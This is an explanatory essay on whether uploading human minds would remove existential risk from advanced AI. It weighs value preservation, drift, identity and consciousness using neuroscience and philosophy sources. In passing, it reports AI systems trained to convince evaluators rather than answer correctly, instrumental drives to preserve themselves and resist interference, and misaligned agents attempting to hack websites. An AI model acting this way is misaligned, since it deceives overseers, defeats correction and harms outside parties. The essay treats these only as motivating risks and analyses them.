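# Would uploading human minds eliminate the existential risk from advanced AI?

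## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. Nobody can do it yet. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think it could remove the worst danger that AI poses. Some have argued on internet forums that if humans digitized their minds, the chance of doom from superintelligent AI would disappear, because humans would have become the superintelligence and would have no alien mind to fear.

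### The terms

An upload is a running computer copy of a particular person's mind. The technique for making one is whole brain emulation, which Sandberg (2014) defined in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain. Technicians would scan the person's brain finely enough to see its neurons and the connections between them. Software would turn the scan into a model, a very large set of equations describing how each neuron responds to its inputs. A computer would then run the model, and a simulated or robotic body would give it something to perceive and a way to act.

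Each step is hard. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map alone is not enough to run one. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that any viable emulation must also include some of the brain's other cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and the changes in wiring that activity causes. No existing model has all of these, even for a worm. Schons also explains that a chatbot is not an emulation, however human it sounds, because an emulation would copy the brain's workings. Language models reproduce what people write using an architecture unlike the brain's, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping.

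A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one thing. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and does not specify where the mind came from. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* notes that a human with enough technological enhancement would count. The claim about uploading depends on this possibility. But an upload is not superintelligent merely because it is digital. A faithful copy of an average physicist would have only an average physicist's abilities until somebody sped it up or improved it.

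An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically reducing humanity's potential. A tyranny that could never end would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, so eliminating existential risk requires more than ensuring survival.

Alignment is the match between what a mind pursues and what a given person or group wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as alignment *to a party*. For example, a system is aligned to its developers if it pursues the objectives they intend. A description of a system as "aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom, because a system can serve its owner perfectly and still be a danger to everyone else.

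### Why people fear AI that is not human

Non-human AI is AI that developers design or train without copying a particular brain. It includes all of today's language models. Developers train these models rather than writing goals into them line by line, and they cannot fully predict or control the result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

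A misguided coin collector is harmless, but people fear what a far more capable system with the same kind of flaw might do. Such a system would have reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the system were also much cleverer than people, they might never get the chance to correct it.

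Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Newer systems have given more cause for concern. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that alignment remains an open scientific problem.

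AI developers have to instill good values in an unfamiliar kind of mind. Advocates of uploading propose to avoid that problem by starting with a mind that already has human values.

### Eon's argument from alignment

The most direct current version of this case comes from Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company that announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, used the announcement to argue for uploading humans. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) assumes that superintelligence will arrive and asks what form it will take and who will get to participate. By default, Andregg argues, a few laboratories build opaque systems and everyone else hopes they are aligned. Andregg would prefer uploads. In this account, a good upload should feel like you, would be free from illness and death, and would be "most importantly aligned", with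 your values, memories, relationships and moral intuitions. It could also run faster than real time and so "keep up with AI", since transistors are, by Andregg's figure, a billion times faster than neurons.

The claim combines two ideas. The first is that an upload gets its values from the person, so nobody has to specify them. The second is that an upload runs on chips, so it could keep up with advanced AI. An advocate needs both, because an upload with good values could do little about AI systems that were much faster than it.

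Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, a preview version of the company's homepage, goes further. It calls a digital human "aligned by definition" and uploading "the only credible path to aligned superintelligence". This is draft wording, so it would be unfair to hold the company to it too tightly. Andregg's announcement, on Eon's official site, uses the milder "aligned", and a later preview page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, drops both phrases. The newer slogan is also a weaker claim, because a world with superintelligence may still contain superintelligence other than uploaded humans.

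The idea that uploads are aligned "by definition" is what attracts many people to uploading, but it leaves open whom they are aligned with. If a copy is exact, it wants what its original wants, at least when it starts running, so it is aligned with that one person. The draft page's reason is that uploads "are humans", which is a different claim, since humans often want incompatible things.

### Koene's argument from competition

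Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, reached a similar recommendation years earlier with a different argument. *Embracing competitive developments* starts from what Koene calls Universal Darwinism, the idea that competition and natural selection operate everywhere and at every scale, on minds as well as on animals. Human minds evolved to help genes survive in the biosphere of one planet, but people care more about the survival of their minds than about their DNA sequences. Koene expects that, over the long run, those who can adapt their abilities and needs to many environments will hold the largest share of any space that intelligent beings dominate. A mind that can live only in a human body would therefore be at a disadvantage.

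Koene proposes making minds independent of any particular hardware. He identifies six technological routes to this and considers whole brain emulation the most conservative, because it re-implements the operations the brain already carries out.

In 2012 Koene argued that uploading would give people a way to keep their place in a new balance of intelligence that includes machines. He pointed out that humans already have experience of such a balance among themselves. He thought it unrealistic to hope, as many people in AI safety then did, for a "friendly" AI with a built-in and permanent concern for human welfare. He said that building one would take global cooperation that nobody can assume, and that nobody knew how to do it. His deeper objection was that people want AI because it learns and adapts, and he considered an adaptive mind with one goal that can never change a contradiction in terms.

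Koene's argument should be kept separate from Eon's. Eon's case depends on the person's values carrying over to the upload, whereas Koene looks forward to changing them. He argues that full access to every operation of a mind would allow gradual experiments on its capabilities and "even the reward functions", so long as the mind still wanted to survive. Andregg also lists "editable" among an upload's attractions, but doesn't say whether the editing extends to values. Koene also doesn't promise safety in the sense of the forum claim. On his account, people stay in the competition, and nothing ends it.

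Koene has also treated this as an open question. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop where Koene asked whether emulation would let humanity keep pace with AI or would add to the danger, for instance if a single uploaded bad actor came to dominate everyone else. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, doubted that emulation would let humanity keep pace, saying that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars.

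Others at Carboncopies have been more confident. Wong (2024), in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, holds it almost certain that no emulation will take over the world. Wong argues that an uploaded brain would have the same tissue and synapses as anyone else's, and that a hundred copies of a person who does not understand nuclear physics would still not understand it. Wong adds that anger fades, plotters get bored, and a determined villain's electricity use and hardware purchases would reveal the plot. This argument has some force if uploads remain ordinary people, but in the forum claim they become superintelligent, so an advocate of that claim would have to revise Wong's argument substantially before using it.

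Others hope that humans will become the superintelligence without being uploaded. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects molecule-sized robots to connect living brains to the cloud in the 2030s, until people and technology are "one and the same", according to MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy proposes using devices that link brains with computers. Both approaches keep the biological brain in use, so they do not raise the question of whether a copy is the same person.

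### Eliminate, lower, or help along the way

People who say uploading would make AI safer may mean any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The strongest is the forum claim: uploading *eliminates* the existential risk from advanced AI. Once humans are the superintelligence, the danger is over.

A more cautious group thinks uploading could *lower* the risk. The forum post *Digital people could make AI safer* states this position in its title. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the reasons. People have long experience of understanding human minds, so they may find emulations easier to interpret than other AI. Emulations could also inherit human motives, whereas the goals of other AI systems are unclear. And scientists would very likely emulate a roundworm before a person, which would give society some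 warning. But 80,000 Hours cautions that emulation "may not fully remove" the risks of other AI, since people might go on to build something more capable than an emulation. It is also not sure that speeding up the technology would be good overall. Schons took up brain emulation mainly in the hope that it would constrain the harms of advanced AI, but given how fast AI has developed, he is now less certain that it would.

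Another view is that uploads could be a useful stage on the way to safe AI. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* suggests, for example, running copies of alignment researchers at high speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* likewise separates the hope of scaling up trusted human thinking during a critical period from the hope of building powerful AI out of emulations. On this view, uploads would help with the work of making AI safe, but would not have to be the superintelligence themselves.

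### The strong claim as seven premises

The forum sentence is short because it leaves nearly everything out. Written in full, the claim that uploading eliminates the risk comes to this:

1. An upload keeps the values of the person whose brain it copies.
2. An upload counts as one of us, so that humanity survives if uploads do.
3. An upload can become superintelligent with those values intact.
4. A superintelligent upload is safe for everyone else, including people who never upload.
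5. Competition among uploads does not erode their values.
6. Uploads can deal with dangerous non-human AI, whoever builds it.
7. Uploads arrive in time, before a non-human superintelligence makes them irrelevant.

Uploading would eliminate the risk only if all seven hold. If the first five hold but the sixth fails, there is a wise and kind superintelligent human, but also a hostile machine that this human cannot stop, so the original danger remains. If only the fourth fails, the superintelligent human is a dictator.

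An argument with seven premises is also weaker than the individual premises make it seem. Somebody who gave each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give all seven together about 48% (0.9⁷). The remaining 52% is the probability that the guarantee fails, not the probability of doom, because a world where a premise fails may still turn out well.

For uploading to eliminate the risk, the chance of catastrophe in a world with uploads has to be practically zero, but for uploading to lower the risk, that chance only has to be smaller than it would have been without them. Uploading might lower the risk even if copying preserves values imperfectly, or if uploads can restrain only some dangerous AI systems. It could also raise the risk, if uploads bring more danger than they remove. The useful-stage version requires even less than lowering the risk does, because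 a copied researcher only has to arrive while there is still work to do and be trustworthy for as long as that work takes.

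## Would an upload keep the values of the person who was copied?

The best argument that an upload would keep the person's values needs very little neuroscience. If technicians scanned a woman's brain and ran the copy at ten times her speed, the copy could outthink her on tasks where more time helps, but it would start with her memories, loyalties and sense of what matters. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) treats a case like this as an existence proof. AI developers do not know how to build a mind that is more capable than they are and reliably wants what they want, but a fast copy of a person would be such a mind, at least for some people.

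Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, writes that he would not exploit his own upload for labour, and that as an upload he would not scheme against his original, even if he ran much faster. He expects both would still want to protect the same family and friends. This is one man's forecast of his own behaviour, so it is weak evidence about people in general, but it makes the hope that an upload would keep its original's values specific enough to debate.

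### Caring a little and caring completely

Wyeth uses the term *weak upload sufficiency* for the claim that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original. He imagines an upload that becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. It would protect its original, give her privileges, and not want any successor to take her apart for raw materials. Wyeth is confident of the claim and barely defends it, because he has never seen a solid argument against it. He allows an exception for an upload that is run 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane, but he thinks any competent project would avoid that.

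*Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with its original. In its most demanding form, the upload acts only on what the original wanted before the scan and gives its own welfare no special weight. Wyeth believes this holds approximately for some people and not for others. He notes that torture could turn almost any upload against its original, and that an upload whose original made it work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take back the life it remembers as its own.

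That second case shows that having a person's values is different from being aligned with that person. Many values are indexical, meaning that they refer to the particular person who holds them. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematics problems, and he would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. An exact copy of him would want to solve them itself. Similarly, two people who each want to live alone in the same house are rivals because they have the same desire. An exact copy would share its original's wishes for the world at large, but a copy of a selfish person would put its own interests first. Strong sufficiency therefore fits altruists and people whose copies would be unusually attached to their originals.

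Weak sufficiency looks plausible for a faithful copy of an ordinary person on its first day. But it guarantees little, since a mind that cares slightly about one human may not care about any others. Both claims depend on the copy being faithful.

### What a faithful copy has to get right

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. An emulation implements the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

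A model can meet this definition of emulation and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, the degree to which a model's predictions match measurements of the real brain, as a separate quantity. They leave aside whether a personality would survive the process, which is the question that matters for values.

The difficulty is that a brain works at many speeds. Over milliseconds, a neuron takes in signals from other neurons and either fires or doesn't. Physiologists have known the equations for this for decades. The connections between neurons change more slowly. Some strengthen or weaken within minutes or hours, and others grow or disappear over days and weeks. The update rules govern these slower changes, and learning and memory depend on them. Developers usually finish training a language model before people use it, and its connections then stay fixed, whereas a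 brain keeps rewiring itself while it is in use.

Suppose a team copied every connection in a brain at its exact strength, then ran only the millisecond signalling. This frozen emulation could return a greeting, recognise a photograph of its mother and finish a sentence, because these abilities rely on existing connections and on activity that lasts for seconds. But it would forget a stranger's name once the subject changed, because its connections could not change to store the name. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, and during that time its moral reactions could be exactly the original's and could not drift. However, its inability to learn would make it a poor researcher and even less capable of acting as a superintelligence.

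An upload meant to work for a long time therefore needs the update rules, which are what neuroscientists understand least. Learning them directly would require watching the same connections in a working brain over hours or days, but the methods that can see single connections in fine detail require dead tissue, so they capture only a single moment. Existing models of learning in neurons fit what happens under artificial stimulation in a laboratory, and nobody knows how well they describe a brain in everyday life. Sleep, hormones, stress and the production of new proteins all affect long-term learning, but the usual models don't include them. Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which substances such as serotonin and dopamine change how large groups of neurons respond. They also say it is unresolved which biological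 details a faithful emulation needs.

Small errors in how an upload learns might be hard to notice. Suppose its connections change slightly too little after a bad outcome. On the first day, it has the original's memories and sense of humor. But it learns less from each regret than the original would have, and after a year it may be bolder and harder to shame, though its friends would still recognize it. The closest human comparison is a person whose long-term medication has altered their temperament. A larger error could push the upload into states that no living brain ever enters, where the comparison with medication no longer applies.

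Not every flaw in a copied brain would be ruinous, since some people lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. But an upload could speak fluently without keeping the person's character, as there is evidence that people's character can change while their speech stays fluent.

### What drugs do to people's willingness to harm

The most useful experiment, reported in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), measured how much money people would give up to prevent electric shocks. The experimenters first set the shock to a level each volunteer found mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went sometimes to the volunteer and sometimes to an anonymous stranger.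 At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

Crockett and colleagues summarised each person's choices with a number, κ, for aversion to harm. Leaving out a correction for the extra weight that people give to losses, the value of switching to an option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the extra shocks. Somebody with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for profit. As κ approaches one, a person will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. They fitted κ separately for shocks to oneself and shocks to the stranger. On placebo, people were more averse to hurting the stranger.

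In one study, 89 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. The drug raised the amount people would pay to prevent a shock to a stranger from 44p to 73p, and to prevent a shock to themselves from 35p to 60p. Over the session, people on citalopram gave strangers about 35 fewer shocks than those on placebo. The drug did not change their pain thresholds, and changes in mood did not explain the result. The effect was larger in people who received more of the drug relative to their body weight.

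In the second study, 86 other volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. This time the effect was in the opposite direction, as people on levodopa delivered about ten more shocks to the stranger than those on the placebo and no longer showed significantly more concern for the stranger than for themselves. This result is weaker (p = 0.04), and a test combining both studies did not establish that the two drugs differ in this respect.

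Other experiments point in a similar direction. In an earlier study by Crockett's group, whose abstract Bownds (2010) quotes, citalopram made people more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024) reports a registered trial with 180 adults in which the hormone oxytocin increased guilt and shame about intentional harm and made people less willing to endorse harming somebody for a greater good. In *Moral judgment and hormones*, Freitas and Osório (2022) reviewed 20 studies and found a trend towards a link between the two, with effects that varied by person and situation.

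All of these drugs and hormones change the brain's chemical state within hours, so these experiments are better evidence about neuromodulation than about update rules. The evidence on learning is broader, but the effects are smaller. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 107 placebo-controlled studies of healthy people. Raising dopamine increased learning from reward or sensitivity to it by 0.26 standard deviations, and raising serotonin increased learning from punishment or sensitivity to it by 0.32. The serotonin effect would put the average person roughly at the 63rd percentile of the placebo group. Many of the studies had weak or poorly reported randomisation, and serotonin's effect across all kinds of punishment task was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Still, an update rule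 has to reproduce traits like how strongly a person learns from punishment.

An advocate could fairly reply that millions of people take citalopram and nobody regards them as alien minds. If an upload differed from its original by about as much as a medicated person differs from an unmedicated one, it would still be well within the normal human range, and engineers might correct the difference by adjusting the simulated chemistry, much as a doctor adjusts a dose. That seems right, and it supports the case that uploads would *lower* the risk. It gives less support to the claim that a particular trusted person's values carry over, because the upload's values would be human but not quite hers. Engineers would also need to know what to adjust, and *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) describes a long and unfinished debate over why serotonin affects the avoidance of harm.

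### Slower changes, and larger ones

Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors. Some of them develop impulse-control disorders: compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour that harms them or others. The German neurological guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (2024) cites a survey of over 3,000 patients in which 14% had such a disorder, and a French study in which 46% of patients taking dopamine agonists developed one within five years. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (2021), about 45% of patients had at least one such behaviour, and each type was more common among those taking agonists than among those who had never taken them.

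These figures vary widely between studies, with published rates ranging from 2.6% to 34.8% (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*). Parkinson's itself damages the dopamine system, and survey researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so surveys alone cannot show how much of this behaviour the drugs caused.

For somebody deciding whether to trust a powerful upload, what the upload does matters at least as much as what it would approve of on reflection. Compulsive gambling is therefore relevant even if it is a failure of control that leaves a person's values unchanged, as when a patient loathes the gambling but can't stop.

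Brain injuries can change moral judgement. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six adults with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is necessary for normal social emotion. The comparison groups were twelve people with injuries elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain injury. The six had broadly normal intellects, with IQs from 84 to 143, but five had severely impaired empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

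Everyone judged 50 imaginary situations. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 with no moral content, or on the 11 where the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. The patients also refused just as everyone else did in eight easy cases of direct personal harm, such as abandoning a baby because caring for it is a burden. But in 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, the patients' odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other injured group. These ratios are rough because there were only six patients.

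The finding has held up well for such a small study. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results from people with frontal injuries and with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite shift in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, who became less willing to harm one person to save several. Psychologists disagree about which theory of moral judgement explains the prefrontal result. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) also points out that the dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody knows what these patients would have done in a real emergency.

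An injury of this kind is much cruder than any mistake a competent emulation team would knowingly accept. But it shows that intelligence, speech and knowledge of moral rules can all survive while judgement in hard cases changes, and this could also happen in an upload. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, a 2025 reanalysis and pre-registered replication with 208 people, suggests that not every disturbance has this effect. Nobody can calculate from this evidence how likely an upload's values are to differ from the original person's, but the evidence does make it hard to believe that a team could leave out the brain's chemistry and still preserve a person's conscience.

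### Drift after copying

Even a perfect copy, update rules included, will change over time, because people do. As soon as it starts running, the upload has experiences that the original lacks, and the faster it runs, the more of them it has. For each year the original lives, an upload running at five times human speed lives five years, and one running at a hundred times lives a century. At 10,000 times, an upload lives about 27 years every day. These changes happen even if nobody deliberately enhances the upload, which would bring further dangers.

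Wyeth accepts much of this. An upload made once and left alone would tend to drift from the original person's state of mind, and it would have to keep studying her to know what she now wants. He suspects that over the long run strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, or sometimes into something worse. The original person changes too, so after a few years it is also unclear which version of her the upload should serve.

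A commenter on the post argued that a faster copy's values would diverge faster, since the commenter's own values had changed in ten years. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so divergence need not be bad. He also could not imagine hating his past self enough to let anyone kill him. The commenter answered that most of this endorsement is close to a tautology, because people judge their changes by the values they have now. The commenter cared instead about whether the earlier person would have approved, and could easily imagine becoming, in some hundreds of years, someone their present self would find horrifying. Wyeth said that his past self does endorse his present one, and that adults change less than children.

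The commenter has the stronger argument on alignment. The original person needs to trust the upload, so her approval is what counts, and she has to give it in advance. Approving each step also doesn't amount to approving the total change. A person might accept who she will be in ten years, and that later self might accept the next, and so on for 300 years, even though the first would recoil from the last. But Wyeth's point about affection is harder to dismiss. Most adults keep some tenderness for the people they used to be, and weak sufficiency requires no more than that. No one knows whether the tenderness would last a thousand years, since no human mind has ever run for that long.

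Running at high speed would also isolate an upload. At a thousand times human speed, it would wait nearly three hours for a friend who took ten seconds to answer a question. Ordinary conversation would be close to impossible, and other people do much to keep a person's values steady. Operators could give the upload companions running at the same speed, though the group might then drift together. They could regularly restart it from a saved copy, but this would erase what it had learned along with any changes in its values. Running it at ordinary human speed is probably safest for its values, but gives up the speed that was supposed to let uploads keep up with AI.

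### How anyone would check

Testing whether an upload behaves like the person may not show whether the copy is faithful. After Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, the Carboncopies Foundation explained in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that the fly's simulated body was already programmed to walk and groom itself. The brain model only switched these routines on and off, and even a random signal generator could produce convincing fly behaviour in such a set-up. The foundation wants evidence that the activity inside the model matches activity inside a real brain, and that an upload carries the particular memories or connection strengths of one individual.

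Behaviour is no easier to interpret in people. Of the 50 situations that Koenigs and colleagues used, 37 would have given no reliable sign that anything was wrong with their patients. A friendly interview would probably reveal even less. Asking for moral opinions may also miss a change in values. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) found that a drug could alter what people chose without altering their judgements of harm. The upload's assurance that it feels the same is weak evidence, because it would be judging its values by those same values.

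A better test would use hard dilemmas and choices that require sacrifice, given to the person several times before the scan and to the upload afterwards. The shock experiment could be adapted for this. Repeating the test before the scan would show how much the person's own answers vary, which testers need to know before they can interpret a difference between the person and the upload. They would have to compare the upload's answers with records of the person's, because with present methods the detailed mapping happens after death.

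Recordings from the person's living brain would help, because testers could check whether the upload's neurons respond as the originals did. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured individual signals from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They add that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation. They call for testing how an emulation behaves in a body and responds to controlled interference, as well as how well it predicts brain activity.

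Update rules are the hardest part to test, because their faults take time to appear. A slightly wrong rule might do no visible harm for weeks, and by then the upload's own experiences could also have changed it. If it seems colder than the woman who was copied, the cause may be faulty software or a normal human reaction to waking up as software. Researchers could make some progress by training an emulated mouse and living mice on the same tasks for months and comparing how they change, although they would learn little about guilt this way. Running several copies of the upload would not identify the cause, because every copy would have the same fault.

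## Would an upload be us, and who would be left out?

According to the forum claim, humans would become the superintelligence, so "we" would have no alien mind to fear. "We" could mean the person who is scanned, humanity as a whole, or whoever carries human values into the future. Suppose a woman uploads, her copy becomes superintelligent, and biological humans later die out while a civilisation of uploads thrives. Somebody who cares mainly about human values may think this went well. But her neighbour, who never uploaded, does not survive, and the woman herself survives only if the copy is her.

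### Does the person survive?

Philosophers disagree about what makes somebody the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person survives if the right mental links join her to someone in the future. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's definitions of two such links. Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct connections, such as remembering an earlier experience. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being eight, but she is strongly connected to herself at seventy-nine, who was strongly connected to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back to childhood. Parfit thought these links, which he called Relation R, mattered more than strict identity. A faithful upload would have them if a brain scan is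 an acceptable way to pass them on.

On the biological view, a person survives only if her brain or living body does. An upload has neither, so it isn't her, even if it has all her memories.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) tests these views on several ways of uploading. He begins with destructive uploading, which many people expect to come first. Technicians would freeze the brain, record it layer by layer, and load the result into a computer. Chalmers warns that even a perfect copy does not guarantee that the original person survives. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same kind of experiences as him, but killing Chalmers would still end his life, even if the twin lived.

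Suppose a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, and that DigiDave is somebody else. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

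One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were gone, which makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Parfit's work. If surgeons put the two halves of a brain into different bodies and both halves worked well, neither resulting person would be identical to the original, but the original would have Relation R to both. Dave might survive in this sense as both BioDave and DigiDave.

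Gradual replacement makes the best case that a person would survive uploading. In Chalmers's example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, using silicon circuits that work in the same way. Losing 1% doesn't seem to turn him into somebody else, and if he is the same person after each step, he is the same person at the end. A critic who thinks Dave dies along the way has to say when. If the steps are small enough, the critic must say that replacing a single neuron killed him. The critic could answer that survival comes in degrees and Dave slowly fades away, but the same reasoning might apply to the ordinary replacement of matter in everyone's brain.

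If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he may also survive one that takes hours or seconds, and perhaps one that happens all at once. Wiley and Koene argued in 2016 that the speed makes no difference. They estimated that replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and found no plausible point between that speed and instant replacement where survival would stop. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, disagrees. A tree survives the gradual replacement of its parts, but destroying and replacing all its cells at once would produce a new tree. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. Gradual replacement involves a lot of immanent causation and sudden replacement little or none, so Weber thinks people could survive gradual replacement but not a scan and copy.

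Weber is right about trees, but the comparison may not settle what happens to people. Chalmers notes that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship seems partly a matter of words, while whether a person survives seems to be a deeper question. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking they could survive destructive uploading too, but would hesitate before trying it.

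Gradual replacement is the uploading method most likely to preserve the person, but it is further from being possible than scanning a dead brain, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape dangerous AI by uploading. It would probably require tiny devices that each learn to imitate a neuron and then take its place, while today's most detailed brain-mapping methods require dead tissue.

Asking an upload whether it is the same person wouldn't help much. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an uploading enthusiast would, by definition, still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

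### What philosophers think

Two surveys of professional philosophers included questions relevant to whether an upload would be us. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, reported the answers of 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments to a 2009 survey. One question was about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, repeated this question in 2020 with a broader group and also asked roughly 1,000 of the respondents what happens to a person when a digital emulation replaces their brain. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

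| Question | Survey | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teletransporter | 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter | 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The two teletransporter results do not show a trend, because the surveys covered different groups and handled skipped questions differently. Comparing the two questions from 2020 is more useful. The original brain is gone in both cases, but only the teletransporter builds a new one. Some philosophers who expect to survive teletransportation probably doubt that a computer could be conscious, or think that a person needs a brain.

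Philosophers' views on survival also vary widely with their theory of personal identity. In 2009, 67% of those who favoured the psychological view thought people would survive the teletransporter, against 12% of those who favoured the biological view. In 2020 the psychological view was the most popular, at 43.7%, well above the share who thought people would survive uploading.

In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, more than half of the people who answered the uploading question thought it would kill the patient, so somebody who refuses to upload is not simply being timid. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim, however, that a popular view among philosophers is likely to be true.

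### Would an upload feel anything?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Consciousness is separate from identity, since Chalmers's twin would be conscious without being Chalmers. It is also separate from behaviour. An upload that felt nothing might still protect the original person's children exactly as that person would have. But if uploads replaced everyone and felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the world they ran.

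Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Chalmers defends this view with another version of gradual replacement. He assumes that each new part does exactly what the old neuron did, so the patient behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage have lost all experience of colour but still describe sunsets perfectly and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds that implausible too, so he concludes that she stays conscious to the end. People often object that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer is a computer, and thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect.

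Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, recently made the opposing case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle" because no silicon part could do exactly what a neuron does. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. Seth also thinks that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. An algorithm stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a living brain has to keep itself going in continuous physical time.

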